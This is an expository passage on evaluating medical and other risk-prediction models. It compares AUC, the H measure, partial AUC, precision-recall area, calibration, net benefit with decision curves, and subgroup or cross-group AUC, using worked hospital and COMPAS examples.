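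Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every model. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend reporting it twice, once with a distribution chosen for the problem and once with a standard one. Hand's original standard treated the two errors symmetrically, which suited rare events badly. In card fraud, for example, a false alarm may cost a bank little more than a phone call, but a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. Hand and Anagnostopoulos, who had heard from a researcher with a base rate of 0.032%, therefore proposed a new standard, the $\text{Beta}(\pi+1,\,2-\pi)$ distribution, which peaks at $c = \pi$, the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, it peaks where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

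Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in 2011 that AUC can be coherent. According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), AUC's defenders rejected Hand's cost distribution as unnatural and showed that AUC is consistent under slightly different assumptions. The key change is to stop assuming that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Instead, the threshold is the score of a person picked at random from the data, whatever the costs. The expected loss then falls in a straight line as AUC rises, and the line is the same for every model.

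This reading answers the objection that AUC is incoherent, but it makes AUC an average over decisions that a hospital screening for a rare disease would almost never make. A threshold set at a random person's score flags half of the population on average. With a base rate of 1%, and with false alarms and missed cases counted as equally bad, models A and B would each misclassify 49.4% of people, and a perfect model would misclassify 49.0%.

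For users who do choose the best threshold, the reply recommended the area under the cost curve instead. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) explains that this measure, unlike the H measure, leaves out the base rate and treats all costs as equally likely. Models A and B tie on it too, because their curves are mirror images. But on the H measure with its newer standard distribution, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless, A scores about 0.60 and B about 0.02.

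That result would be a poor guide for someone who thinks a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, since B would do less harm. The standard distribution peaks at a ratio of 99 but is very wide, with about half its weight on ratios below 2.4. Hand and Anagnostopoulos allow users to narrow the distribution around their own estimate, which seems much better than the default for a safety decision. They also limit the criticism of AUC to systems that judge each person only by comparing their own score with a threshold. A care programme that invites the 3% of patients with the highest scores is different, because each patient's place also depends on the other patients' scores.

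Hand's argument is convincing for anyone who plans to set a threshold based on costs. But it doesn't follow that the H measure should replace AUC as the headline score. A single average still hides the choice between A and B, so whoever chooses the threshold needs to see the curves.

### Measuring only the useful part of the curve

The partial AUC leaves out thresholds that nobody would use. If staff can't tolerate a false positive rate above 5%, the developer measures the area under the curve between 0% and 5% and divides it by the width of that range to get the average sensitivity. A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.06. If the hospital insists on catching at least 90% of cases, the developer can restrict the area to sensitivities of at least 90%. There, A wrongly flags 87.5% of healthy people on average and B wrongly flags 38%.

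The limits of the false positive range need a justification, because a small change to them can reverse the ranking when the curves cross nearby. Over false positive rates from 20% to 40%, B's average sensitivity is 0.75 and A's is 0.72. If the range starts at 15% instead, A leads 0.71 to 0.69. A developer who sets the range after seeing the curves can therefore choose whether A or B ranks higher.

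Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate is simpler and usually more useful for a decision. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients a month and its staff can handle about 100 false alarms, which is a false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, A catches 60 of the 100 cases and B catches two or three. The hospital can then ask whether missing 40 cases is acceptable. With A, it should also look at nearby thresholds, because accepting the last 99 false alarms catches, on average, less than half an additional case in total.

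Estimates of a low false positive rate are imprecise because they depend on very few test cases. With 1,000 negative cases in the test set, a developer aiming for a 1% rate sets the threshold so that ten of them raise alarms. In new patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. A's precision would then be 55% at the lowest rate and about 25% at the highest. Companies that screen language model traffic need far lower false positive rates, so they need many more negative cases to measure them.

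### The precision-recall area

Many researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve over AUC when positive cases are rare. At a base rate of 1%, model A scores 0.61 on this measure and model B scores 0.02. The gap arises because the measure favors one kind of model, which isn't always the right one to use.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show where it comes from. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, and let $q(t)$ be the share of all people who score above it. Then

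$$\text{AUC} = 1 - E\bigl[\text{FPR}(t)\bigr]$$

$$\text{precision-recall area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

Both formulas use the same false positive rates, but the second divides them by the share of people the model flags. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so the second formula gives a false alarm there much more weight than one further down. AUC weights them equally.

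The seven patients from the start illustrate this. Ranked from highest score to lowest, they are infected, not, infected, not, infected, not, not. Swapping the second and third patients would raise AUC from 0.75 to 0.83, and so would swapping the fourth and fifth instead. The precision-recall area, calculated as the average precision at each infected patient, starts at 0.76. The first swap raises it to 0.87, but the second raises it only to 0.81. Yet if the hospital wants to catch all three infections, only the second swap helps, by reducing false alarms from two to one.

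The emphasis on high scores can also affect fairness. When one group has a much higher base rate than another, its members tend to fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as the base rate in the other group approaches zero, the correction that most improves the area under the precision-recall curve will lie entirely within the high-rate group. The proof assumes that predicted risks in the low-rate group are perfectly calibrated, which is rarely true of real models.

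Simulations tested the effect in two equally large groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. In one experiment, each round shuffled the scores slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best result. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by the precision-recall area improved it in the group with more positive cases and worsened it in the other. Results on four real data sets were weaker. They were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, though the bias grew as the base rates moved apart. Developers choosing between a few finished models may therefore see less harm than the simulations suggest.

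The team also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the precision-recall area is better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Many cited a paper that recommends looking at precision-recall curves, which is different from recommending the area under them.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for comparing models before anyone knows how serious each kind of error will be. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false positives waste money and no groups compete for a benefit. These recommendations seem right. They also recommend AUC for early cancer screening, where misses are very harmful. Their argument for this use is less complete, because AUC gives no extra weight to the low-scoring cases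 that matter most in screening. AUC suits screening better than a measure that favours high scores, but a partial AUC restricted to high sensitivity would suit it better still.

Their objections concern choosing between models. For a buyer, the low precision-recall area of Sepsis Watch is still a useful warning that many alarms may be false. The next step is to ask for the precision at the threshold the hospital plans to use. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, similarly says that whether a sepsis alarm works in practice depends on its precision, its false positive rate and how repeated alerts affect clinicians' workload and trust.

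### Using separate thresholds to rule in and rule out

Each system so far has used one threshold to sort everyone into two groups. A hospital could instead let the system act only on very high or very low scores and send the remaining cases to a doctor. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its "safety-aware ROC framework".

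Clinicians first set two targets. The rule-in target is the lowest acceptable precision, which is the share of people flagged as ill who really are ill. The rule-out target is the lowest acceptable negative predictive value, which is the share of people cleared by the system who really are healthy. The software then searches all the scores in local data for the lowest threshold that meets the rule-in target and the highest that meets the rule-out target. Cases between the two thresholds fall into a "gray zone" that a human must review. The framework also measures the area of this zone on the ROC graph, called the gray zone area.

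Models A and B have the same AUC, but with both targets at 100%, B can decide more than half of the cases without a doctor and A can decide less than 1%. Of the 10,000 people, A can rule in 60 and rule out nobody, which leaves 9,940 for a doctor. B can rule out 5,940 and rule in nobody, which leaves 4,060.

In simulations, Kim and colleagues found the same kind of difference between two models with nearly identical AUCs of 0.960. With both targets at 100%, the gray zone area was 0.709 for the model whose scores overlapped widely between ill and healthy people, and 0.344 for the model whose scores were more tightly grouped.

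Two commercial mammography systems, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, had AUCs of 0.928 and 0.882 on the same 1,000 past cases. With targets below 95%, the gray zone shrank faster for the first system. With the targets at 100%, however, the first system could rule out 167 cases without missing a cancer, while the second could rule out 290, a difference of 123 (95% interval 87 to 150). A hospital that wanted to spare its radiologists the clearest negative scans would have done better with the second system, despite its lower AUC.

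The 100% figure describes those 1,000 cases and may not hold for later patients. The single lowest-scoring cancer determines how many cases each system can rule out, so one more cancer with an unusually low score could greatly reduce the number. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds at such strict targets may be unstable because few cases have scores that extreme, and they call for larger tests at several centres.

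The targets also depend on the base rate. About 40% of the mammograms in the comparison showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. If only 1% of people have a disease, a system that clears everyone has a negative predictive value of 99%, so a rule-out target of 99% would provide no protection. The hospital should therefore set the target well above the share of people who are healthy, and also check how many of the ill people the system clears.

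Another weakness is that each target applies to the average of a zone. With a rule-out target of 99.9%, model B could clear its 5,940 certain negatives and about 250 more people, each with a 2.5% risk of being ill. Around six of those 250 would have the disease, but the zone would still meet the target because the thousands of certain negatives lower the average risk. A hospital can prevent this by also setting a maximum risk for any one person it clears, provided that the predicted risks are accurate.

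When an AI system decides some cases automatically, safety depends on the doctors who review the rest. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models how a radiologist would perform if an AI system automatically called the lowest-scoring mammograms negative and the highest-scoring ones positive. The results depend on how closely the radiologist's scores agree with the AI's, and calculations that treated the two as independent did not match the performance projected from real readings. When the AI was much better than the radiologist, combining them could greatly improve on the radiologist alone, even where no combination beat the AI alone. A hospital therefore needs scores from its AI system and its radiologists on the same cases before it can estimate how many cancers the two together would miss.

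## Checking predicted risks and weighing the cost of errors

A limit on the risk of any patient the system clears protects people only if the predicted risks are accurate. AUC does not measure whether they are, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer applies a strictly increasing function $g$ to every score, then $g(p_i) > g(q_j)$ exactly when $p_i > q_j$, and ties stay ties, so every pair counts the same in Hanley and McNeil's formula and the AUC stays the same.

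Halving every predicted risk is one such change. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 will have a stroke, and doctors offer a preventive drug to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%.

| People | True risk | Strokes | Treated on true risks? | Halved risk | Treated on halved risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 12 | no | 1% | no |
| 300 | 16% | 48 | yes | 8% | no |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | yes | 20% | yes |

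The AUC is 0.81 with either set of risks. But with the true risks, the drug reaches 88 of the 100 people who will have a stroke. With the halved risks, it reaches only 40, because the rule misses everyone whose true risk is between 10% and 20%.

### Comparing predicted and observed risks

A calibration plot shows whether predicted risks match how often the event occurred. The developer sorts people by predicted risk, divides them into perhaps ten groups of equal size, and plots the share of each group who had the event against the group's average predicted risk. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Points above it mean the predictions are too low. Because a single group can contain people with very different risks, many statisticians draw a smooth curve through the individual cases instead.

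*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the AUC was 0.91. But there were 23% more malignant tumours in total than the model predicted, and the calibration curve lay above the diagonal almost everywhere, which means the predicted risks were generally too low.

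Two numbers describe the most common errors. Both use the log odds of a risk, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\hat p$ as the predicted risk, the developer fits two equations to the test data:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{event}) = a + \text{logit}(\hat p)$$

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{event}) = a' + b\,\text{logit}(\hat p)$$

The calibration intercept, $a$, should be 0. If it is positive, the predictions are too low on average. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which means its predicted odds should be multiplied by about 2.25, so a predicted risk of 10% should have been about 20%. For women near that threshold, the model's error was roughly the same as in the stroke example.

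The calibration slope is $b$, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. If $b$ is 0.5 and $a'$ is 0, for example, people with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and people with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%. A slope below 1 often occurs when a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of its predictions was about right.

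A model can have a good calibration intercept and slope but still overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat the calibration plot, with its confidence intervals, as the main evidence. They advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, an older check that gives only a p-value. It can miss serious errors in a small sample and flag trivial ones in a very large sample.

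Models in other fields can also rank cases well but predict the wrong risks. *Beyond AUC*, a review of cancer prediction (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026), describes colorectal cancer models that ranked patients by risk acceptably well but needed recalibration for each country before doctors could give individual patients meaningful risk estimates.

### How balancing the training data distorts risks

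Developers sometimes cause miscalibration by trying to correct class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. They can discard negative cases at random until the two groups are the same size (undersampling), duplicate positive cases (oversampling), or use SMOTE to create artificial positive cases that lie between real ones.

Balancing the data distorts predicted risks by a predictable amount. If the base rate is $\pi$, balancing multiplies the odds of the event by $(1-\pi)/\pi$, and a model trained on the balanced data will multiply each person's odds by roughly the same factor. At a base rate of 1%, the factor is 99, so someone with a true risk of 1% gets a predicted risk of 50%. The calibration intercept should be about −4.6, which is $-\ln 99$.

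van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this in simulations with logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. They varied the base rate, the number of predictors and the size of the training set over 24 scenarios, ran each 2,000 times, and tested every model on 100,000 new cases. Without correction, the median intercepts stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. After correction, they were −4.5 or lower at a base rate of 1%, and −2.1 or lower at a base rate of 10%.

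The corrections did not make up for this by improving ranking. The uncorrected models had a median AUC at least as high as that of the corrected models in every scenario. Undersampling often lowered the AUC, which is unsurprising given how much data it discards. With 2,500 people and a base rate of 1%, it leaves about 25 positive and 25 negative cases for training.

The team found the same pattern in real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. All the models had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.80, but those trained on balanced data greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. Balancing appeals to developers because it catches more cases at the default threshold of 50%. Logistic regression without balancing caught only 31% of the cancers at that threshold, while the models with balancing caught about 70%. But lowering the threshold to 19% for the model without balancing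 had much the same effect, and its predicted risks remained accurate.

Shifting the risks back down afterwards corrected the average error in nearly all the simulations, but this gains the developer nothing unless balancing has improved the ranking. The study did not test neural networks or other complex models, which might rank cases better after balancing. But the change in the odds comes from the data, not from logistic regression, so a developer should expect inflated risks from any model until a calibration plot shows otherwise.

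### Deriving net benefit from the threshold

An accurate risk of 10% still doesn't tell a doctor whether to prescribe the drug. That depends on the benefit $B$ of treating someone who would otherwise have a stroke, and the harm $H$ of treating someone who would not. For a person with risk $r$, the expected benefit is $rB$ and the expected harm is $(1-r)H$. The threshold $t$ is the risk at which the two are equal:

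$$tB = (1-t)H \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A doctor who treats at a predicted risk of 10% therefore accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and so considers the harm of an unnecessary treatment to be one ninth of the benefit of a necessary one. The threshold plays the same role as the cost $c$ in Hand's loss function.

Net benefit uses this ratio to put both kinds of result on one scale. Each true positive (TP) counts as 1, each false positive (FP) costs $t/(1-t)$, and the total is divided by the number of people, $n$:

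$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Suppose two models, C and D, each assess 1,000 people, of whom 100 will have a stroke. At a threshold of 10%, the results are as follows.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80 | 200 | 78% | 0.080 − 0.022 = 0.058 |
| Model D | 40 | 30 | 91% | 0.040 − 0.003 = 0.037 |
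| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.100 − 0.100 = 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |

Model C has the same net benefit as a system that finds 58 of the future stroke patients and treats nobody unnecessarily. Model D has higher accuracy and precision, but C finds 40 more of these patients, and its 170 additional unnecessary treatments offset only about 19 of those 40. Treating everyone has a net benefit of exactly 0 because the base rate equals the threshold.

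Net benefit also shows the harm from bad calibration. In the example with the halved risks, it falls from 0.053 to 0.033 while the AUC stays at 0.81.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each model, one for treating everyone and one at 0 for treating nobody. The reader finds their own threshold on the horizontal axis and chooses the strategy with the highest line there. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that C and D are yes-or-no tests and that each flags the same people at every threshold.

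| Threshold | Cost of a false positive | Model C | Model D | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.033 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 0.43 | −0.006 | 0.027 | −0.286 |

For a very safe drug, with a threshold below about 3%, the best policy is to treat everyone without using either model. Model C is best between about 3% and about 19%, and model D is best above that. At a threshold of 30%, using C is worse than treating nobody.

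When a model predicts risks, raising the threshold also changes who gets treatment, so miscalibration affects the curve. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian cancer data, the models trained on balanced data had negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above. Doctors who used those thresholds and acted on these models would have done more harm than good by their own standards, even though the AUCs were as good as those of the models trained without balancing.

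A miscalibrated model can still be useful, as ADNEX shows. Its predicted risks were too low, but it beat both default strategies across the whole range of thresholds that clinicians from several countries proposed for advanced surgery, 5% to 40%. So a hospital with a miscalibrated model should check the decision curve before rejecting the model, and recalibrate it if possible.

### Which measures to report

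The choice among measures is easier with the idea of a proper measure, one whose expected value is best when the model reports the true probabilities. The Brier score is an example. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For someone with a true risk of 20%, a prediction of $p$ has an expected score of

$$0.2\,(1-p)^2 + 0.8\,p^2 = 0.16 + (p-0.2)^2$$

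Lower scores are better, so no prediction can do better than 20%. Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has the same property but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Statisticians call both strictly proper scoring rules because only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. AUC is proper in a weaker sense, since the true risks give the best expected AUC but so do the same risks divided by 100.

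Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures by two criteria. The first is properness. The second is a clear focus, which means that a measure should either describe statistical performance or assess decisions with a proper account of the costs of errors, not both. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that 17 measures met both criteria and 14 met one. Only the F1 score, a combination of precision and sensitivity popular in machine learning, met neither.

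| Domain | Question | Measures assessed | Recommended for every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do people with the event get higher risks than people without it? | 3 | AUC |
| Calibration | Do predicted risks match observed frequencies? | 6 | Calibration plot |
| Overall performance | How close are the risks to the outcomes? | 9 | Plot of the risks in people with and without the event |
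| Classification | Does the threshold put people in the right group? | 11 | None |
| Clinical utility | Does the model lead to better decisions? | 3 | Net benefit with a decision curve |

Van Calster and colleagues include AUC in their recommended set as a measure of ranking, but they say that no AUC value is high enough to label a model useful. They warn against 15 measures, including accuracy, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve and the partial AUC. Authors may report sensitivity and specificity, or precision and negative predictive value, but only as descriptions alongside the recommended set.

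Their recalibration of ADNEX shows why they distrust accuracy. After they corrected the risks, accuracy at a 10% threshold dropped from 79% to 69%, and F1 fell too. Accuracy dropped because the corrected model found about 13 more cancers but recommended advanced surgery for about 105 more women with benign tumours. A 10% threshold treats finding one more cancer as worth nine false positives, so this is a small improvement. Net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444, whereas choosing by accuracy would have favoured the uncorrected model.

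The advice against partial AUC is less convincing when a practical constraint sets the range. Van Calster and colleagues object that a requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" can imply very different thresholds, depending on the base rate and the specificity. That is a good reason not to pick such a limit by convention. But if a hospital's staff can handle only a limited number of false alarms, it makes sense to measure performance within that limit.

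They also class the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risks across groups, as strictly proper. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) cites critics who say that it isn't proper. It certainly isn't strictly proper, since a model that gives everyone the base rate has an expected error of zero without distinguishing between any two people. A low calibration error should therefore be reported with an AUC, and a high AUC with a calibration plot.

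### Averaging over uncertain base rates and costs

Model C looked better than D at a threshold of 10% in a population where 10% of people would have a stroke. If only 1% would, and both models keep the same sensitivity and false positive rate, C's net benefit falls to −0.016, while D's stays just above 0. D has the higher net benefit when the base rate is below about 5%. A developer who plans to sell to many hospitals may not know whether each hospital's base rate is above or below that level.

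Flores, Smith and colleagues propose averaging net benefit over the plausible base rates. The user fixes the relative cost of errors, then names the lowest and highest plausible base rates, $\pi_{\min}$ and $\pi_{\max}$. The average gives equal weight to equal steps in the log odds:

$$\frac{1}{\text{logit}(\pi_{\max})-\text{logit}(\pi_{\min})}\int_{\text{logit}(\pi_{\min})}^{\text{logit}(\pi_{\max})}\text{net benefit}(\pi)\;d\,\text{logit}(\pi)$$

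On this scale, about half of the weight between one in 10,000 and one in 100 lies above one in 1,000, whereas a plain average over the base rates would put nearly all of it there. For base rates between 1% and 10%, the average net benefit is 0.008 for model C and 0.012 for model D, so D is the safer choice for a developer who knows only that range.

Models that predict risks need an extra step, because their predictions become wrong when the base rate changes. The method corrects them by multiplying each person's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For example, a 20% risk in a population with a base rate of 10% becomes about 2% where the base rate is 1%. Flores, Smith and colleagues derive a formula, called the DCA log score, that gives the average without integration. It is a version of log loss that limits each score to the range in which a change of base rate could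 alter the decision. Their definition of net benefit rewards true negatives instead of penalising false positives, so its values differ from those above, but it ranks models in the same order.

The adjustment assumes that ill people have the same mix of symptoms and test results everywhere, and that healthy people do too. Metz's warning about early and advanced disease is a reason to doubt this. If a clinic has a lower base rate because it sees patients earlier in their illness, the model's sensitivity may also be lower there.

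The team applied its approach to predictions of death in intensive care, using the public part of a US data set. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predicted risks were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. The team could compare the sizes of these two effects directly because log loss splits into one part for calibration and another for how well the model separates cases. The sample was too small to support conclusions about the full data set, so the example illustrates the method more than it provides a finding about the predictions.

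The DCA log score leaves out uncertainty about costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, deal with that separately, starting from the Brier score. For a user who always sets the threshold that matches their costs, the Brier score equals the average loss over all cost ratios from 0 to 1, each equally likely. Critics had objected that no doctor would consider most of those ratios. The remedy is to average only over a plausible range, from $a$ to $b$:

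$$\frac{1}{b-a}\Bigl(E\bigl[(y-\text{clip}(s))^2\bigr]-E\bigl[(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the predicted risk, $y$ is the outcome, and "clip" raises any value below $a$ to $a$ and lowers any value above $b$ to $b$. The second term removes the part of the score that even a perfect model would have.

The range of thresholds can change which model scores best. American guidance on tamoxifen, a drug that helps to prevent breast cancer, has used risk thresholds of 1.66% and 3%, and other authors use 2%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had trained to perform well around 2%. That model had the worst Brier score, 0.042 against 0.026 for the others. But between 1.66% and 3%, its average loss was about 18% lower than theirs. Choosing a model by the ordinary Brier score would therefore have meant rejecting the best one for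 this decision.

When costs and base rates are both uncertain, the exact formula is so complicated that Flores, Smith and colleagues leave it to future work. A developer can still calculate net benefit for a grid of plausible values and look for combinations where the model does harm.

### Disputed costs, small samples and ignored alarms

The range of thresholds for ADNEX implies that some clinicians put the harm of unnecessary advanced surgery at a nineteenth of the benefit of necessary surgery, and others at two thirds. Replacing net benefit with accuracy or AUC doesn't avoid this subjective judgment, since accuracy treats both errors as equally bad and AUC, on Hand's account, takes its weights from the model's own scores. A decision curve at least shows whether the disagreement matters. For ADNEX it doesn't affect whether to use the model, which beats both defaults across the whole range.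 For C and D it does matter if the disputed range includes 19%, and then the weighting has to be decided by clinicians and patients rather than by a statistic.

Patients also differ in how high a risk must be before they want treatment. One may accept surgery at a 5% risk, while another wants to wait until the risk is 30%. Calibrated risks let each patient apply their own threshold, which is a strong argument for giving doctors the predicted risk as well as an alarm.

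Averaging over patients is harder when they value outcomes differently. Flores, Schiff and colleagues give the example of men with prostate cancer who value survival equally but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Net benefit counts every true positive as 1, even though the men who mind the side effects most gain less from treatment. The bounded Brier score avoids this problem by holding the harm of a missed cancer constant and varying the harm of treatment, but it would be wrong for patients who differ in how much they value survival.

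Small samples are a more practical problem. Suppose C flags everyone D flags. With 1,000 people, C's net benefit at a threshold of 10% is 0.021 higher than D's, with a 95% interval from about 0.008 to 0.034. With the same rates among 200 people, 20 of whom have strokes, the interval runs from −0.007 to 0.049, so D could be the better model. Early guidance was to include at least 100 to 200 events in a validation study, and newer methods calculate the number needed for each study.

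Van Calster and colleagues nonetheless exempt clinical utility from their advice to report confidence intervals, citing a recent debate. In decision theory, someone who must choose today should take the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain that benefit is. This is reasonable for a doctor choosing between two available models, but a hospital that can wait for more data needs the interval, as does a buyer who must judge a claim of safety.

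Finally, net benefit assumes that people act on the threshold and that treatment works as well as the threshold implies. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues argue that even a model that stays calibrated after deployment can harm patients through the treatment decisions it prompts. Doctors may also ignore alarms, and they might well trust model C less than D because about 71% of C's alarms are false, compared with 43% of D's. If they acted on a random half of C's alarms but all of D's, C's net benefit would drop from 0.058 to 0.029, below D's 0.037.

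## Finding the groups on which the system fails

Net benefit adds up results over everyone the system assesses. A hospital could therefore choose model C because it has the highest net benefit, without noticing that C misses most of the strokes in one group of patients. Those patients may share a sex, a subtype of disease or a make of scanner, and sometimes nobody has recorded the feature they share. Such a group can be even harder to detect from AUC, because many of the pairs it counts compare people from different groups.

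### How groups combine into one AUC

Every pair contains one positive and one negative case. If group $a$ has a share $P_a$ of all the positive cases and group $b$ has a share $N_b$ of all the negative cases, then $P_a N_b$ is the share of pairs that match a positive from $a$ with a negative from $b$. Adding up all the combinations gives

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_a\sum_b P_a\,N_b\,\text{AUC}_{a,b}$$

where $\text{AUC}_{a,b}$ is the chance that a random positive from $a$ outscores a random negative from $b$. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, state this result for any number of groups.

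Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 patients from a specialist clinic, 900 of whom have a disease, and on 1,000 people from a screening programme, 100 of whom have it. The AUC is only 0.60 within each group, but every clinic patient scores higher than everyone from the screening programme.

| Positive case from | Negative case from | Share of pairs | AUC for these pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
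| Clinic | Clinic | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.054 |
| Clinic | Screening | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 | 0.810 |
| Screening | Clinic | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Screening | Screening | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.054 |
| All | All | 1 | | 0.918 |

The pooled AUC is 0.918, mostly because 81% of the pairs compare an ill clinic patient with a healthy person from the screening programme. A system that scored clinic patients above screening participants, and scored people at random within each group, would reach 0.90. So the developer could report an excellent AUC for a system that gives doctors in either place very little help.

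The pooled AUC can also be lower than the AUC of every group. For example, two groups could have the same number of positive and negative cases and an AUC of 0.90 each, with everyone in group 1 scoring higher than everyone in group 2. Half of the pairs of one positive and one negative case would then contain people from different groups, and only half of those pairs would be ranked correctly, so the pooled AUC would be 0.70.

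This makes the pooled AUC a poor standard for judging a group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a metric that flags any group whose AUC falls below the overall AUC by more than a set tolerance. The metric would flag both the clinic and the screening programme, by a margin of 0.318, even though the system ranks the two groups equally well. It would also miss the two groups with an AUC of 0.90, although no threshold can catch any case in group 2 without raising an alarm for everyone in group 1.

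Sensitivity is easier to interpret. Overall sensitivity is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the positive cases, so it lies between the lowest and highest group sensitivities. The overall false positive rate is likewise an average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the negative cases.

A small group of positive cases barely affects either kind of measure. If 95% of positive cases have an AUC of 0.95 against all the negatives, and the system ranks the other 5% no better than chance, the pooled AUC is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9275. The AUC would still be 0.93 if 7% of the positive cases scored below every negative case and the rest scored above every negative case.

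### Comparing people across groups

Hospitals usually apply one threshold to everyone, so it matters how one group's scores compare with another's. A group's own AUC contains no information about this, as the example of Allegheny County's child welfare tool showed.

Suppose that scores in two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that the gap between the average scores of ill and healthy people is the same in both groups. Everyone in group 2, however, scores half a standard deviation lower than comparable people in group 1. The hospital sets the threshold so that it catches 80% of the cases in group 1.

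| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC within the group | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that an ill person outscores a healthy person from the other group | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 7% |

The system misses nearly twice as large a share of the ill people in group 2 as in group 1. The second row shows this disparity, but the equal AUCs do not. That row gives what Kallus and Zhou call the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, and they recommend checking the difference between its two values.

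Kallus and Zhou compared scores across races using the data behind the dispute over COMPAS, whose developers had argued that its AUC was about the same for Black and White defendants. They trained their own model, without the COMPAS scores, on records of 6,167 people to separate those who did not reoffend within two years from those who reoffended violently. The AUC was 0.737 among Black people and 0.701 among White people, which seems to favour Black defendants slightly. But a Black person who did not reoffend had only a 60% chance of being scored as lower risk than a White person who reoffended violently. With the races reversed, the chance was 81%. A second model, trained with a method designed for ranking, had almost the same gap.

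In heart disease data from the Framingham study, the AUC was 0.768 for both women and men. However, men who developed the disease scored higher than healthy women in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it scored higher than healthy men in 73.7%. When there is a gap in this direction, a single threshold for both sexes will tend to miss a larger share of cases among women than among men.

A well-built model can still show a cross-group gap. If one group has a higher base rate, a model with limited information will give that group's healthy members higher scores too, even when its predicted risks are accurate. The COMPAS model was well calibrated for both races. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't have both calibrated risks and equal error rates, so removing the gap may make the predicted risks less accurate. The cross-group AUC is most useful for showing which group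 bears more of the errors. The hospital or court still has to decide whether to accept that imbalance, and the decision depends on what the labels record. In criminal justice, a difference in recorded reoffending may partly reflect a difference in policing.

### Hidden strata and shortcuts

All of these comparisons require a record of who belongs to which group. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied groups that the labels do not distinguish. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and less solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, and a system may find one kind much more easily than another. Its sensitivity for a hidden group can be low for years without anyone calculating it.

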